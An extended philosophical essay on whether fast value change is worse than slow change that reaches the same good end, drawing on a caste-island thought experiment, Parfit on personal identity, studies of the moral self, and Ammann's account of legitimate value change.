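# Does the speed of value change matter if the outcome is good?

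## The question, and what "fast" means

Value change is a change in what a person or a society cares about for its own sake. Sociologists, psychologists and historians study how it happens, and philosophers ask when it is an improvement. A recent philosophical literature deals with moral revolutions, which are deep changes in the moral outlook and practice of a whole society, such as the end of duelling or foot-binding. Writers on these subjects mostly argue about the direction of change. This report is about its speed. If a quick change and a slow one lead to the same good values, is the quick one worse? If so, is speed bad in itself, or bad because of what it does to the people who live through it?

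Imagine two islands, each with a caste system. Birth determines what work people do, whom they marry and where they sit in the temple, and most islanders, high-born and low-born, think this is right. Both islands eventually come to value all their people equally and live accordingly. The change takes 120 years on the slow island and five on the fast one. Afterwards, a visitor could not tell the islands apart by their laws, their marriages or what their people care about. Is anything worse on the fast island? It is easy to feel that something is, but much harder to say what.

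### What changes, and how much at once

An islander may stop defending caste because she learns that it keeps good farmers off good land. If she only ever wanted a full granary, she has corrected a belief about how to get it, and her values are the same. Her values change when she comes to care about her lower-caste neighbours for their own sake, or stops caring about rank for its own sake.

Values can change in several ways. Nickel (2025), in *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change*, revives a list that the philosopher Nicholas Rescher drew up in 1967. A society can acquire or abandon a value, distribute it differently among its members, rank it higher or lower against other values, apply it to new things, or change the standard for living up to it. The islands do at least two of these at once, since they abandon inherited rank and extend to everyone a regard they used to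 keep for the high-born. Nobody has a unit for adding these changes up. The sociologist Hartmut Rosa (2011), in *Terrorists and High-Speed Surfers*, calls the measurement of rates of social change an unresolved challenge, and notes that Peter Laslett distinguished nineteen such rates. We can still compare the islands because they make the same change, so the fast island changes 24 times as fast in any unit. Comparing the speed of the end of caste with that of the end of duelling would require a common unit.

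The change in values must also actually happen within the five years. *Recent Work on Moral Revolutions* (Klenk, O'Neill and colleagues, 2022) suggests that a revolution can build slowly even when behaviour changes suddenly. *Understanding value change* (van de Poel, 2022) describes an extreme version, taken from the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in which everyone in a group follows a norm they privately dislike because each believes that the others approve of it and would punish anyone who broke it. Surveys in Sudan, Djibouti and Burkina Faso found low support for female genital cutting although the practice was widespread. If the fast island were like that, its people would have spent the five years discovering that others shared their private views, rather than changing their values. We therefore stipulate that most islanders sincerely value caste at the start and sincerely value equality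 at the end.

Pace is the amount of value change per tick of a stated clock. If V is the total change and T the number of ticks it takes, the average pace is V/T. Step size is how much changes before anyone can respond. If the change is steady and people need r ticks to notice it and respond, each step is about V × r/T. Suppose each island has an assembly that meets once a year. Between meetings, 1/120 of the change happens on the slow island and 1/5 on the fast island. If the fast island's assembly met monthly instead, its steps would shrink to 1/60 of the change, though its pace per year would stay the same. A change can also have a slow average pace but one enormous step, as it would on an island that kept its old values for 119 years and dropped them in the 120th.

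### Harm, wrong and risk

People who object to the speed of the fast island may have different complaints. One is that speed leaves people worse off. A sixty-year-old priest loses his income and status with no time to learn another trade. A family that spent its savings to marry a daughter into a higher rank finds within months that the rank no longer brings any advantage.

Another complaint is that speed wrongs people, whether or not it harms them. Perhaps the reformers' method gave the islanders no chance to slow or stop the change in their values. On some views, that makes the change illegitimate whatever values result, and the islanders might still have a grievance even if they are happier afterwards.

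Another complaint is that the change was risky. An island that remade its morality in five years might have ended up with a new caste on top and nobody in a position to object, and it may have avoided this by luck. These complaints also require different evidence. A count of ruined priests would support the charge of harm, but it wouldn't show that anybody was wronged or that the island came close to a worse outcome.

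All three are easy to confuse with a dislike of where the change leads. *Tales from the Drift Wars*, by the game designer Frank Lantz, paraphrases a series of debates about AI and future values. In them, the economist Robin Hanson tries to get his opponents to say whether they object to the values of the future, the world that goes with those values, or the speed of getting there. That is a fair question for anyone who complains about change.

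### The same-destination test

One way to test whether speed itself matters is to compare two histories that have the same start and the same end and differ only in pace. Any objection to fast change that remains in this same-destination test is about pace, and the rest were about the destination.

"The same end" means that people end up with the same values and the same life lived by them. If the people of the fast island go on hating one another for what happened in those five years, the two islands have not reached the same end. A critic who points to that hatred may have an excellent reason to go slowly, but the reason is that speed led to a worse end.

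Complaints that people were harmed or wronged can pass the test, but the risk of a bad outcome cannot, because the outcome is good by assumption. Risk still matters, since islanders in the first year have to choose a pace without knowing how things will turn out. One might also argue that reformers wrong people by gambling with their society, even if the gamble succeeds. That complaint passes the test because it concerns how the reformers treated people, not how things turned out.

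No two real histories could differ only in pace. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart, whose view van de Poel reports, holds that people form their values mainly before adulthood and change them little afterwards, so a society's values change largely as new generations replace old ones. The slow island has time for four thirty-year generations, so its values can change without any islander changing their mind. The fast island has only five years, so mostly the same adults must come to think differently. This is possible, since some studies find that migration, education or a terrorist attack can shift adult values. Someone who prefers the slow island may therefore like its slowness, or may like that its values changed through generational replacement rather than through adults changing their minds. The fast island also reaches equality 115 years earlier, and any advantage of slowness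 has to outweigh that.

If an objection does pass, the next question is how pace matters. Pace has instrumental significance if it matters through its effects, and final significance if it matters in itself. To test for final significance, we can imagine removing the effects one at a time: the priest gets a pension, everyone weighs the reform and consents to it, and the good outcome is certain from the first day. If the fast island still seems worse, either pace has final significance or we have overlooked an effect, which is always worth checking for.

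"Final" is a safer word here than "intrinsic". A thing's intrinsic value depends only on its intrinsic properties, and pace looks like a relation between a change and a clock. Philosophers disagree about whether such a relation can make something valuable for its own sake. Van de Poel cites Christine Korsgaard, and Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen, as holding that it can, and Tucker as replying that the supposed cases are really cases of intrinsic value. Someone who believes pace has final significance can avoid the dispute by saying that the whole history, including the clock, has the value.

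### Good by whose values?

So far the islands' end state has simply been "good". By what standard?

By the islanders' original values, equality is a calamity, and the fast island is worse off because equality arrives there 115 years sooner. Someone with those values would prefer slow change to fast, but only because it delays the calamity, and would like it even better if the change never came.

But the old values may include more than the rules of caste. A religion that ranks people by birth may also teach that all souls have equal worth, and a believer who took that teaching seriously might approve of where the island ends up. People disagree about how far past generations would approve of their descendants. In one of the debates that Lantz paraphrases, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz expects that most of them would, on reflection, endorse most modern values, including the rejection of slavery.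 Hanson answers that they would object to abandoned gods, neglected lineages, a lack of respect for elders, and romance placed above family devotion. Mowshowitz replies that many of the old attitudes served practical needs that no longer exist. That may be true of some of them, but a person who honours his ancestors for their own sake has no reason to stop when the practical need ends.

Judged by the new values, the end state passes too easily. People usually approve of holding the values they have, so an island that went from equality to caste would pass as well. The new values can also be used to judge the past. Klenk and colleagues quote the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah on how people look back after a moral revolution: "What were we thinking?" By this standard every year of caste was a year of injustice, and the slow island did worse because it had 115 more of them. The slow island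 therefore does better by the old values and the fast one by the new, but both judgments depend on the direction of the change and the number of years spent on either side of it, and neither is yet about pace itself. People who can appeal only to the new values also have special reason to look into how the change happened, because the change itself produced their approval, so that approval can't show that the change was good.

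The remaining possibility is a standard independent of both. Moral realists can offer one, since they think that values do not depend on what anyone thinks or wants. Van de Poel lists four verdicts that such a standard allows on a change in what people value: progress, regress, neutrality, or uncertainty about which of these it is. The realist can say that the low-born were always owed equal regard and that both islands made progress when they came to see it. The extra years of caste still count against the slow island, but it now makes sense to ask whether anything counts against the fast one. However, it is hard to explain how people find out about values that exist independently of their minds, and islanders in the second year of a rapid reform have no easy way to check whether it is right. Realists may therefore care about pace mainly because it affects whether people get the answer right.

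Most anti-realists, who think that values do depend on minds, would say that the change can be judged by a standard other than the values the islanders held before or after it. The desire-based accounts that van de Poel discusses usually base such a standard on what people would want if they were fully informed or did not know their own place in society, or on what they want to want, rather than on what they happen to want. For example, a high-born islander who enjoys deference may wish that she did not. Van de Poel doubts that the standard can rest on desire alone, and uses a model by the philosopher Graham Oddie to show why. In the model, people who care about one another revise their desires until everyone wants the same things, but if one of them is an egoist, the rest may adapt until they all want what he wants.

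Pace raises a more specific difficulty, because the conditions under which desires or beliefs count may include time. On the philosopher Philip Kitcher's pragmatist account, as Nickel describes it, values progress as they become more acceptable to dissidents in an "ideal conversation". If the conversation is hypothetical, nobody needs to hold it, and equality can be equally good on both islands. But if values are good only when people accept them after an actual conversation that is long and free, then an island that rushed the conversation has not reached the same good end, however similar its laws and sentiments are, and the same-destination test does not apply. An anti-realist who holds this view should say so at the outset. Everyone else can use "good" to mean good by a standard that does not depend on how quickly the islanders got there.

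### Which clock?

Is five years fast? Appiah calls a revolution "a large change in a small time", but Klenk and colleagues find no agreement that moral revolutions must be quick. Robert Baker allows for many generations between a revolutionary idea and a change in a community's behaviour, and Nigel Pleasants thinks such change is often slow and piecemeal. According to van de Poel, the social psychologist Geert Hofstede claimed that cultural values typically need 50 to 100 years to change unless an extreme event intervenes, though later measurements suggest shorter intervals. By Hofstede's estimate, the slow island changes at an unhurried pace and the fast one remarkably quickly. None of this explains why a year, which is just the time the earth takes to orbit the sun, should matter morally.

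Generations look more promising as a measure of speed. Rosa uses them to measure social change, with work and family as his examples. When change is inter-generational, a son inherits his father's trade and the pattern outlasts them both. When it is generational, each person chooses a trade and a spouse, generally once. When it is intra-generational, jobs and marriages change within a single life. Describing Rosa's account on the JHI Blog, Bart Zantvoort dates these three paces to before about 1800, 1800 to 1970, and since 1970. Unlike years, generations bear on whether what people learned when young still holds when they are old. They also bear on what people can remember, since Rosa puts living memory at 80 to 100 years, the period covered by three or four generations alive at the same time. By the time the slow island finishes changing, the old order in its full strength is beyond living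 memory, while every adult on the fast island remembers it. Hanson also prefers to measure change by generations. In his 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion*, an article about AI by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, he traces the trouble with fast change to how much values shift within overlapping lives.

We can also measure the speed of value change against economic growth. In the debates that Lantz paraphrases, Hanson says that the world economy now doubles about every 15 years, and that 20,000 years ago doubling took a quarter of a million years. At today's rate, the slow island's change spans eight doublings and the fast island's spans a third of one. But a band of foragers who changed their values over 120 years would have done so in about one two-thousandth of a doubling, so by this measure they changed some 700 times faster than the fast island. This odd result suggests that growth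 is at best a stand-in for something else. Hanson seems to have adaptation in mind. He thinks that people could keep up even if the economy doubled every year, while Mowshowitz thinks that our ability to adapt is already borderline.

We could also measure time in rounds of reflection, in which people propose a change, try it, hear objections and revise. This can reverse which island counts as faster. If the slow island takes up caste once a generation, it has four rounds in 120 years. If the fast island takes it up every month, it has sixty rounds in five years, so it changes one-fifteenth as much per round as the slow island.

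### A thousand years of thought in one

To see how much calendar time matters by itself, imagine a society of minds that think a thousand times faster than ours. It has the same caste system as the islands and gives it up in one calendar year. In that year, its members argue as much as we would in a thousand years.

| Clock | Slow island | Fast island | Fast minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 120 | 5 | 1 |
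| Years' worth of thought | 120 | 5 | 1,000 |
| Generations, if lives shorten as thought speeds up | 4 | 1/6 | 33 |
| Generations, if lives stay as long as ours | 4 | 1/6 | 1/30 |
| Harvests | 120 | 5 | 1 |

If calendar speed counted against a change, the fast minds' change would be five times as objectionable as the fast island's. Yet the fast minds had more than eight times as much thinking time as the slow island, so a critic who accused them of haste would struggle to say what they had given too little thought. If the whole fast island instead fell into a dreamless sleep for 115 years halfway through its reform, the change would take 120 calendar years. The sleep would not help the priest, who would still lose his livelihood within five waking years. Intuitions about such odd cases deserve only modest trust, but the example of the monthly assembly supports the same point without them.

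Thinking time can't simply replace calendar time as the measure of speed, because the fast minds' crops grow no faster than ours. If the case against caste depends partly on what happens when low-born families farm the good land, the fast minds have only one harvest to learn from, while the fast island has five. They have plenty of time to argue but little evidence to use. Whether they also go through few generations depends on how long they live, which thinking a thousand times faster does not determine.

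We also shouldn't assume that the year feels like a thousand years to them, or that its pains count a thousand times as much. People reason this way about animals. *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the argument that birds and insects which can see faster flicker than we can may experience more time in each second, so their welfare should count for more. Mogensen (2023), in *Welfare and felt duration*, grants that felt duration seems to be what matters to how good or bad an experience is, but argues that no known account of felt duration makes this plausible. The example of the fast minds doesn't require settling this, because it concerns how many arguments they could consider, not how long the year seemed.

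Calendar speed alone, then, is unlikely to be what matters. In the interview *Acceleration and resonance*, Rosa complains of structures that change too fast "for thorough analysis, for understanding and planning", a mismatch he calls desynchronisation. Even someone who thinks that pace matters in itself has to say what it is measured against, and will want something more than calendar time. Gradualism is the view that slower change in smaller steps is better, other things equal. The arguments for it compare the pace of value change with the fading of the psychological links that join a person to an earlier self, the time it takes to make a value one's own, the succession of generations, and the adjustment of livelihoods and customs (the economic historian Karl Polanyi's comparison). They also compare it with the discovery and repair of mistakes, reflection before a society commits itself,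 and the growth of each stage of a history out of the one before.

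## Whether a person survives a sudden change of values

A woman whose values change overnight wakes up with the same body, the same name and a memory of going to bed. The argument that something like a death has still happened rests on a view about why survival matters. The philosopher Derek Parfit sketched this view in *Later selves and moral principles* (1973) and developed it in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

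### What matters in survival

When people say that a man is no longer the same person after an accident, they mean that the same man now has a different character. Parfit distinguishes numerical identity, which is being one and the same thing, from qualitative identity, which is being exactly alike. It is natural to think that only numerical identity matters when we fear death. On this view, what matters is whether someone alive next year will be him, however much he has changed.

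Parfit thinks that what matters in survival is how the earlier and later minds are related, whatever causes the relation. If a machine scanned a traveller, destroyed her body and built an exact copy on Mars, the copy would remember her childhood, love her husband and intend to finish her book. Philosophers argue over whether the copy would be the traveller, but Parfit thinks the trip would be about as good for her as ordinary survival, because the copy's mind would carry on from hers.

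He distinguishes two such relations. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an intention, or still having a belief, desire or trait. It comes in degrees, since a person may have thousands of links to herself yesterday and only a few to herself twenty years ago. Connectedness is strong if she has at least half as many links from one day to the next as nearly everyone has. Continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness. A woman of sixty may have very little in common with herself at twenty and still be continuous with her, because on every day in between she was strongly connected to herself the day before.

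Parfit thinks both relations matter, and knows of no argument that either matters more. If only the chain mattered, he would have nothing to regret in losing his love for everyone he now loves, as long as the chain held. But he would regret it very much. He also does not want his life to be "very episodic", with his concerns always fluctuating.

### An argument against sudden change

From these materials one can build an argument about speed:

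1. What matters in survival comes in degrees.
2. Shared values are part of what matters.
3. A sudden change of values breaks many of these links at once.
4. So a sudden change of values resembles dying, even if the person who wakes up is better.

People who think that survival is all-or-nothing will reject the first premise. They can cite a case that Parfit adapts from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A surgeon is about to hurt a prisoner and, during the pain, erase the prisoner's memories and give him Napoleon's character. The prisoner seems to have reason to dread all of the pain, which suggests that he will be there to feel it. Parfit responds by imagining a range of operations, from one in which the surgeon flips a single switch and the patient loses a few memories to one in which he flips every switch. It is hard to believe that any single switch makes the difference between life and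 death. Parfit concludes that in the middle of the range "Will it be me?" is an empty question, because once we know which links remain, there is nothing further to find out. Someone who rejects this conclusion can still think a sudden change of values is a misfortune, but not that it is a partial death.

The second premise works only if values count for much more than other links. If every link counted equally, a person who replaced a few central values overnight would keep nearly all her links, since she would still have her memories, her skills and most of her beliefs. The chain would also hold by Parfit's test, which requires at least half the usual number of links. Parfit may think values do count for more, since he says he would rather suffer amnesia than have an operation that gave him "a quite different and obnoxious character". But his preference may depend partly on the new character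 being obnoxious, not just different.

The conclusion also claims too much. Parfit holds that a future person's value to me depends on how closely that person is connected to me and on whether I value that person's features. Suppose hypnosis rids a man of his untidiness, laziness, fear of flying, craving for nicotine and all his memories of a wretched life. He has lost many psychological connections to his earlier self, but he may be delighted. Parfit's test is what the man himself thinks of the new features. The fact that the islands' end state is good by some independent standard does not console a priest who wants to keep the reverence for rank he will lose, though it may console a high-born woman who wishes she did not enjoy deference.

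### Ten values, slowly or overnight

Suppose a 20-year-old islander has ten central values, including rank, ritual purity and the honour of her family. In one version of her life, she replaces one value every three years, at 23, 26 and so on until she is 50. In the other, she replaces all ten overnight. She keeps nine of her ten values through each change in the slow version, but none through the overnight change. In both versions, though, she has none of her original values at 50.

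The obvious objection to the argument is that slow change only spreads the same loss over more years. We can make the objection exact by supposing that the overnight change comes when she is 36 and a half, the average age at which she gives up a value in the slow version. If we follow her until she is 53 and count one unit for each year she holds each original value, the total is 165 in both versions. If the overnight change came at 50, the total would be 300. So at 20 she has reason to care when she will lose her values, but this count gives her no reason to care whether she loses them all at once.

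However, her later selves also have links to one another, and whether slow change gives her life more unity than sudden change depends on when the sudden change happens. If we pick two moments at random from those 33 years, she holds on average 6.4 of the same values at both in the slow version, but only five if she changes overnight in the middle. If she changes overnight at 23 or at 50, the average is 8.3, because she lives nearly the whole period with one set of values.

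A defender of slow change can reply that these totals leave out the chain of small changes between the islander's old values and her new ones. At every point in the slow version, someone a year or two later will still care about at least nine of the ten things she cares about, whereas on the eve of the overnight change, she can expect nobody to care about any of them afterward. If continuity matters as well as connectedness, the slow version has something the fast one lacks.

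But an unbroken chain of values may be worth little to someone once all her original values have gone. Parfit mentions a wooden ship that carpenters repair over fifty years until none of the original wood is left. It is still the same ship. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, whom Parfit quotes, thought that ships and trees can survive great change "providing the change be gradual", though he denied that persons are like this. Gradual repair may settle whose ship it is, but it would not comfort someone who loved the old oak. The islander at twenty is in a similar position if she loves rank and purity for their own sake. Gradual change does help her at each step, because when one of her ten values goes, she can use the remaining nine to judge its replacement. But that advantage concerns how she comes to hold her new values, and she could have it without surviving any more fully.

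David Velleman's essay *Persons in Prospect* helps to explain why the reply can seem stronger than it is. Velleman complains that Parfit's phrase "what matters in survival" covers several different questions, including why we should care about the self who will survive and what kind of survival is worth wanting. Parfit's dislike of an episodic life answers the latter question. A person can reasonably dislike changing suddenly from one set of concerns to another without thinking that somebody dies at each change. The chain therefore supports the comparison with death less well than it supports the claim that a sudden change can make a life worse.

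### Growing up

Nearly everyone goes through something like the slow version. A woman of forty may share almost none of the central values she had at eight, and she remembers little of that year. Her parents may miss the child, but they do not think she died. The defender of slow change says this is because a chain of small steps connects the girl to the woman. The objector says it shows that losing old values matters little, at any speed, when better ones replace them.

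To separate these explanations, suppose a girl keeps her childhood values until the night before her eighteenth birthday, then wakes with the values she would otherwise have reached gradually. She remembers all eighteen years. The change baffles her friends and worries her parents. She has missed the years of holding some childhood values and some adult ones, and that may be a real loss. But she has lost only the childhood values she would have lost in an ordinary adolescence, and she kept them longer. It is hard to see how her change resembles death in any way that ordinary adolescence does not.

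Another difference in the case of the doctor's visit is the cause of the change. Parfit considers a version of the psychological view on which continuity of character requires a normal cause, such as growing older, a deliberate effort to change, or a natural response to experience. Tampering with the brain would not count. Slow changes often have normal causes and overnight ones often suggest tampering, but not always. A child may grow up within a week of a parent's death. A surgeon might flip one switch in a patient's brain every three years for thirty years, and few of us would find the slowness reassuring. Parfit himself can't object to sudden change on this ground, since he thinks continuity can have any cause.

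Growing up is also usually an improvement, at least in the adult's view. If the continuity between child and adult were what made growing up tolerable, a slow change for the worse should be tolerable too.

### The Russian and his wife

One of Parfit's cases describes a slow change for the worse. A young Russian in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. As a socialist, he plans to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will automatically give the land away and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He says that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think that he has ceased to exist. By middle age he has lost his ideals, and he asks her to let him revoke the document and tells her that he releases her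 from her promise.

Most of us think that a person of sound mind can always release someone from a promise made to him, so ordinarily the husband could release his wife from her promise. There are exceptions for clouded judgment, as when a smoker who has made a friend promise to withhold cigarettes begs for one, but the middle-aged Russian is thinking clearly. His wife can consider herself bound only if she thinks that, in some sense, she made her promise to someone else. Parfit finds this thought natural. She loves the young man she married, and to her the cynic who now asks for his land is at most that man's later self.

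In this story the man's ideals fade over years. The chain from the young man to the old one presumably never breaks, but his wife still feels that she has lost him. If he had lost his ideals overnight, she would have known which day she lost him. Parfit says that talk of successive selves suits cases with a "sharp discontinuity", and that where the links weaken smoothly we have to speak of degrees instead. So a sudden change makes it easier to say when one self gave way to another, but it need not make the loss greater.

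His remarks on punishment fit this reading. He thinks a man deserves less punishment if he now has only weak links to himself at the time of the crime. One of his examples is a ninety-year-old Nobel Peace Prize winner who confesses to having injured a policeman in a drunken brawl at twenty. He also says the links may be weak after a great discontinuity, such as the conversion that turned a pleasure-seeking youth into St Francis. The prize winner lost links over seventy years, while St Francis may have lost them quickly, but in both cases how much punishment the man deserves depends on how many links are left.

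The same change can also seem gradual to the person who changes and sudden to someone else. Parfit quotes a passage by the novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn about Nadya, who has waited fourteen years for her husband and fears that a stranger with his name will walk in. He could have changed gradually over those years, but she would encounter the whole change at once.

### How people judge identity after moral change

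The wife's reaction is not unusual. In *The essential moral self*, Strohminger and Nichols (2014) ran five online studies of which mental changes seem to make someone a different person. In one, 148 Americans read about Jim, an accountant who has part of his brain replaced after a car crash. Each reader was told either that he had lost nothing or that he had lost one particular capacity. They then rated the statement that the patient was still Jim, from 1 for complete agreement to 7 for complete disagreement. The average was 2.3 when he had lost nothing, 2.7 when he could no longer recognise objects, and 3.7 when he had lost either his memories or all his desires. It was 4.8 when he had lost his moral conscience, the only average on the side of disagreement.

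In another study, 209 people imagined pills that each remove a single trait, and rated how much each pill would change the person who took it, from 0 to 100 per cent. Moral traits averaged 61 per cent, personality traits 52, and desires and memories about 40 each. Moral traits also ranked highest when participants imagined a soul entering a new body or a person being reborn. These results give some support to the assumption that values count for more than their number would suggest, at least in other people's judgment.

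None of the five studies varied the speed of a change, but two of them allow a rough comparison between sudden and slow change. One used pills, which presumably work at once. In the other, the last study, 79 people imagined meeting a friend they had known at 25 and not seen for forty years, and rated how much various changes would alter the friend's true self. The average rating for moral changes was 62 per cent, almost the same as for the pills. This match is only suggestive, because the two studies used different people, traits and wording, and because someone who has not seen a friend for forty years is in Nadya's position.

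People may also judge a change for the better differently from a change for the worse. The philosopher Kevin Tobia tested this in 2015 with the story of Phineas Gage, a railway worker who survived an iron rod through his skull in 1848 and, as people usually tell it, became a worse man. Participants read a version in which he deteriorates or one in which he improves. They then read about two characters who disagree over whether he is still the same person, and marked on a seven-point scale whom they agreed with. Framing the question as a disagreement matters because people often say "he's a different person" to mean only that someone has changed a great deal. Tobia's later paper, *Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics*, summarises the finding that people see a change for the worse as more disruptive to identity than a change for the better, apart from any effect of the change's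 size.

In LSE's *Gauging Personal Identity*, Tobia suggests that the Russian example may be persuasive partly because of the same effect. For a second experiment, he reversed the story so that the young man starts with anti-socialist ideals and changes for the better. It is harder to picture a wife mourning that young man when a kinder husband asks her to release him. The same-destination test concerns good outcomes, so relying on cases of moral decline like Gage and the original Russian probably makes good value change look more like death than it is.

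Improvement still seems to make some difference to identity. *Investigating the Moral Self*, a summary of later work, reports that Prinz and Nichols (2016) found that people judge moral changes in either direction to disrupt identity more than memory loss does. One explanation of Tobia's result is that people think everyone is good deep down, so a man who improves seems to become more himself. Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017) cite experiments in which adults described other people's true selves as morally good. But a replication of Newman and colleagues' related study did not support this explanation on one measure. According to PCI Registered Reports' *Reply to decision letter #372*, participants rated how far a change belonged to a person's "surface self", and good and bad changes scored almost the same, at 47.4 and 47.6. The replication did not test Tobia's result itself.

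Such experiments are good evidence of what people mean by "the same person" and what they care about in others, but weak evidence about survival. Strohminger and Nichols suggest that we attend to moral traits because these predict who will make a good friend or partner, and that we may judge our own identity by other rules. A man who lost all his memories might feel adrift even if his friends thought he was much the same. The judgments also vary from person to person. *Investigating the Moral Self* reports that people who score higher on a measure of psychopathy give moral traits less special weight, or none. Even a study that compared ten changes overnight with ten changes over thirty years would show only whether speed makes a person seem to be gone, not whether changing faster made her lose more of what she had reason to want.

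A person's own view of how he has changed may also affect whether others see him as the same person. The Brains Blog's *Neuroethics Symposium on Tobia’s “Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics”* describes a commentary by Jennifer Rowe, who asks whether people would more readily see Gage as the same person if he knew how his character had changed and embraced the change.

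## Whether values acquired suddenly are one's own

A woman can survive a sudden change of values and still doubt that the new ones are hers. If an islander goes to bed despising her low-born neighbours and wakes up caring about them, she may suspect that somebody put the concern there. She is unlikely to doubt that the concern is hers if it grew over ten years of eating and working with them. But in the slower case she also chose to spend the time, could have stopped, and got to know her neighbours. To find out whether speed matters here, we have to separate it from those differences.

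### Aspiring, converting and drifting

The philosopher Agnes Callard uses "aspiration" for the slow work of acquiring a value that one only half grasps. Suppose a high-born islander starts eating with low-born families. She senses something good in sitting down as equals, but she can't yet say what it is. She has what Callard calls proleptic reasons, which rest on a dim, early grasp of a good that she hopes to understand better. She sees enough good in the meals to have a reason to go, but doesn't yet value them fully, so she still has something to aspire to. Each meal improves her grasp a little and gives her a better reason to go to the next.

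In *Can We Change Values?*, an episode of the podcast Minds Almost Meeting with Robin Hanson, Callard describes valuing something as being disposed to believe it is valuable, to want to do something about it, and to have feelings such as loss or anger because of it. She is glad that square dancing exists but has no interest in it, so she has the belief without the rest. This may explain why aspiration usually takes time. An argument might change the islander's mind about caste in an afternoon, but her taste for deference and her disgust at a shared cup might last for years.

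People also change by converting and by drifting. In *Big Decisions*, the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit (2006) argues that ordinary decision theory, which tells people to weigh their options by what they want, suits only middle-sized decisions. It doesn't help someone choose between identical boxes of cornflakes, an example Oxford University Press (2021) uses to explain her view. It also runs into trouble with decisions big enough to change what the chooser wants. People can make such decisions deliberately, which she calls opting, but they can also convert or drift. A convert moves abruptly from one outlook to another, which need not be religious; people have converted to and from communism. A drifter reaches a new outlook in small steps, none of which seemed at the time like a decision about what sort of person to be.

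People can drift into new values slowly, which is a problem for the view that slowness makes values one's own. Imagine another high-born islander who lets her servant sit down because of his bad knee, then hires a low-born clerk because his wages are low, then stops going to the temple because it is far away. After twenty years she no longer cares about rank. She took as long as any aspirant, but she never asked whether she should change, and she might be surprised to hear that she had. The aspirant seems to have the better claim to her new values because she was trying to see something.

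Fast acquisition is also more common than it looks. Hanson points out in the same conversation that people, having short lives, hastily pick things up from parents and films without considering the alternatives. He infers that we should be readier to reconsider our values. It also follows from his point that if a value had to be acquired slowly to be one's own, many of the old values that a sudden change replaces would not have been one's own either.

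### Choosing an experience that will change one's preferences

The philosopher L. A. Paul, author of *Transformative Experience* (2014), thinks that choosing to become different raises a problem for rational choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains the problem as one about experiences that teach people what they could not have known beforehand and also change their central preferences. Paul's examples include becoming a vampire and, more ordinarily, having a first child. A woman deciding whether to have a child might try to imagine how much she would like being a mother. But she doesn't know what it will be like, and once she is a mother she will want different things. In a passage quoted in Rushton's *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*, Paul says only that someone who has never had a child can't make the decision rationally by imagining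 it in this way, not that nobody can make it rationally.

Ullmann-Margalit tells a story about a man who put off having children because his friends had all become boring after having theirs. He eventually had a child, became boring in the way he had feared, and was happy. He had not wanted to have these new preferences, but once he had them, he approved of having them. She asks who should judge whether he chose rightly, and on whose behalf.

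Values can also change slowly, as they often do when people fall in love. Smiling at someone is not transformative, and neither is having coffee or dinner with them, but after several decades a person may have become someone they could not have imagined. They made a series of small choices instead of a large one, and although they could not see where they were going, they could imagine each next step before taking it. Like the islander who replaces one value in ten, they could also judge each step by the values they kept. But a drifter has these advantages too, and a person can reasonably accept every step without ever considering where the steps lead.

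Some of Paul's critics think people can know more in advance than she allows. Elizabeth Harman argues that someone who has looked after a much younger sibling has some evidence of what being a parent is like, and Amy Kind thinks a person with a good imagination can use the experience of babysitting to imagine it. If they are right, a person can prepare slowly for a sudden change and understand it before it happens, even when the change itself, like having a child, can't be made in small steps.

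### Three jazz lovers

Nora Ammann's *The Value Change Problem*, a sequence of posts about how AI systems may alter what people care about, proposes a way to tell acceptable value changes from unacceptable ones without first deciding which values are good. Ammann calls a change legitimate if it comes about in an acceptable way. The term comes from political philosophy, where it concerns how institutions work rather than whether their decisions are good.

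Three of her characters come to love jazz. Daniel is so bored at a jazz concert that he falls asleep, but he has an inkling that he is missing something. He listens attentively for several weeks, goes to more concerts and comes to love the music. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological techniques to make its members love it. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommender system, the software that chooses what a video platform shows its users, supplies one jazz video after another, and a few weeks later Finley is obsessed.

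Ammann expects most people to find Daniel's change unproblematic and Elsa's objectionable, although both end up loving the same music. She thinks the main difference is how far each directed the change and could slow, halt or redirect it. Daniel followed his own inkling and could have given up at any time. Elsa may have chosen to go to the first meetings, but the cult then exploited her psychology to keep her from turning back. Finley's case is somewhere in between. Nobody used coercion, but Finley had no inkling to follow and the platform served its owner's interests. Ammann is harsher about such platforms in a later post, *Risks from causing illegitimate value change*. She counts a change as illegitimate when a firm steers its users' values, because the users take no meaningful part in the change and the platform's design makes it harder for them to correct course.

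These verdicts don't depend on speed. Daniel and Finley both change within weeks, and nobody would think better of the cult if it had taken twenty years to change Elsa. Ammann says people should be able to slow a change down, but Daniel can have that ability without using it. He might hear one extraordinary solo, realise what his friend has been talking about, and love jazz by the time he gets home. As long as he was free to leave, Ammann's test gives no reason to think less of his new love of jazz.

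A reader's comment on the later post suggests a different test, which compares what people come to value with what they would have valued without the system's influence. This would protect Finley from manipulation. However, as the commenter admits, it would also count against a good change that would not have happened otherwise, such as a taste for jazz that Finley got from a well-chosen recommendation. The test also ignores speed, because it compares only the values people end up with.

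### The hanging bridge and the peace button

Another reader objected that Ammann's standard is too strict. Someone might reasonably decide to cross a hanging bridge, knowing that stopping in the middle is dangerous and that they won't be able to change course on the way. Similarly, the reader suggested, a change of values could be acceptable even if nobody could correct it once it had begun, as long as the person endorses it now and would also endorse it if they knew more and had thought for longer.

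Ammann saw the appeal of the example, but doubted that we can rely on what a better-informed version of someone would want. There may be several such versions who disagree, and we don't know what any of them would accept. She admitted that her standard would forbid pressing a button that magically made everyone in the world peaceful, unless the button somehow preserved legitimacy for everyone involved. She still thought it too risky to give the standard up.

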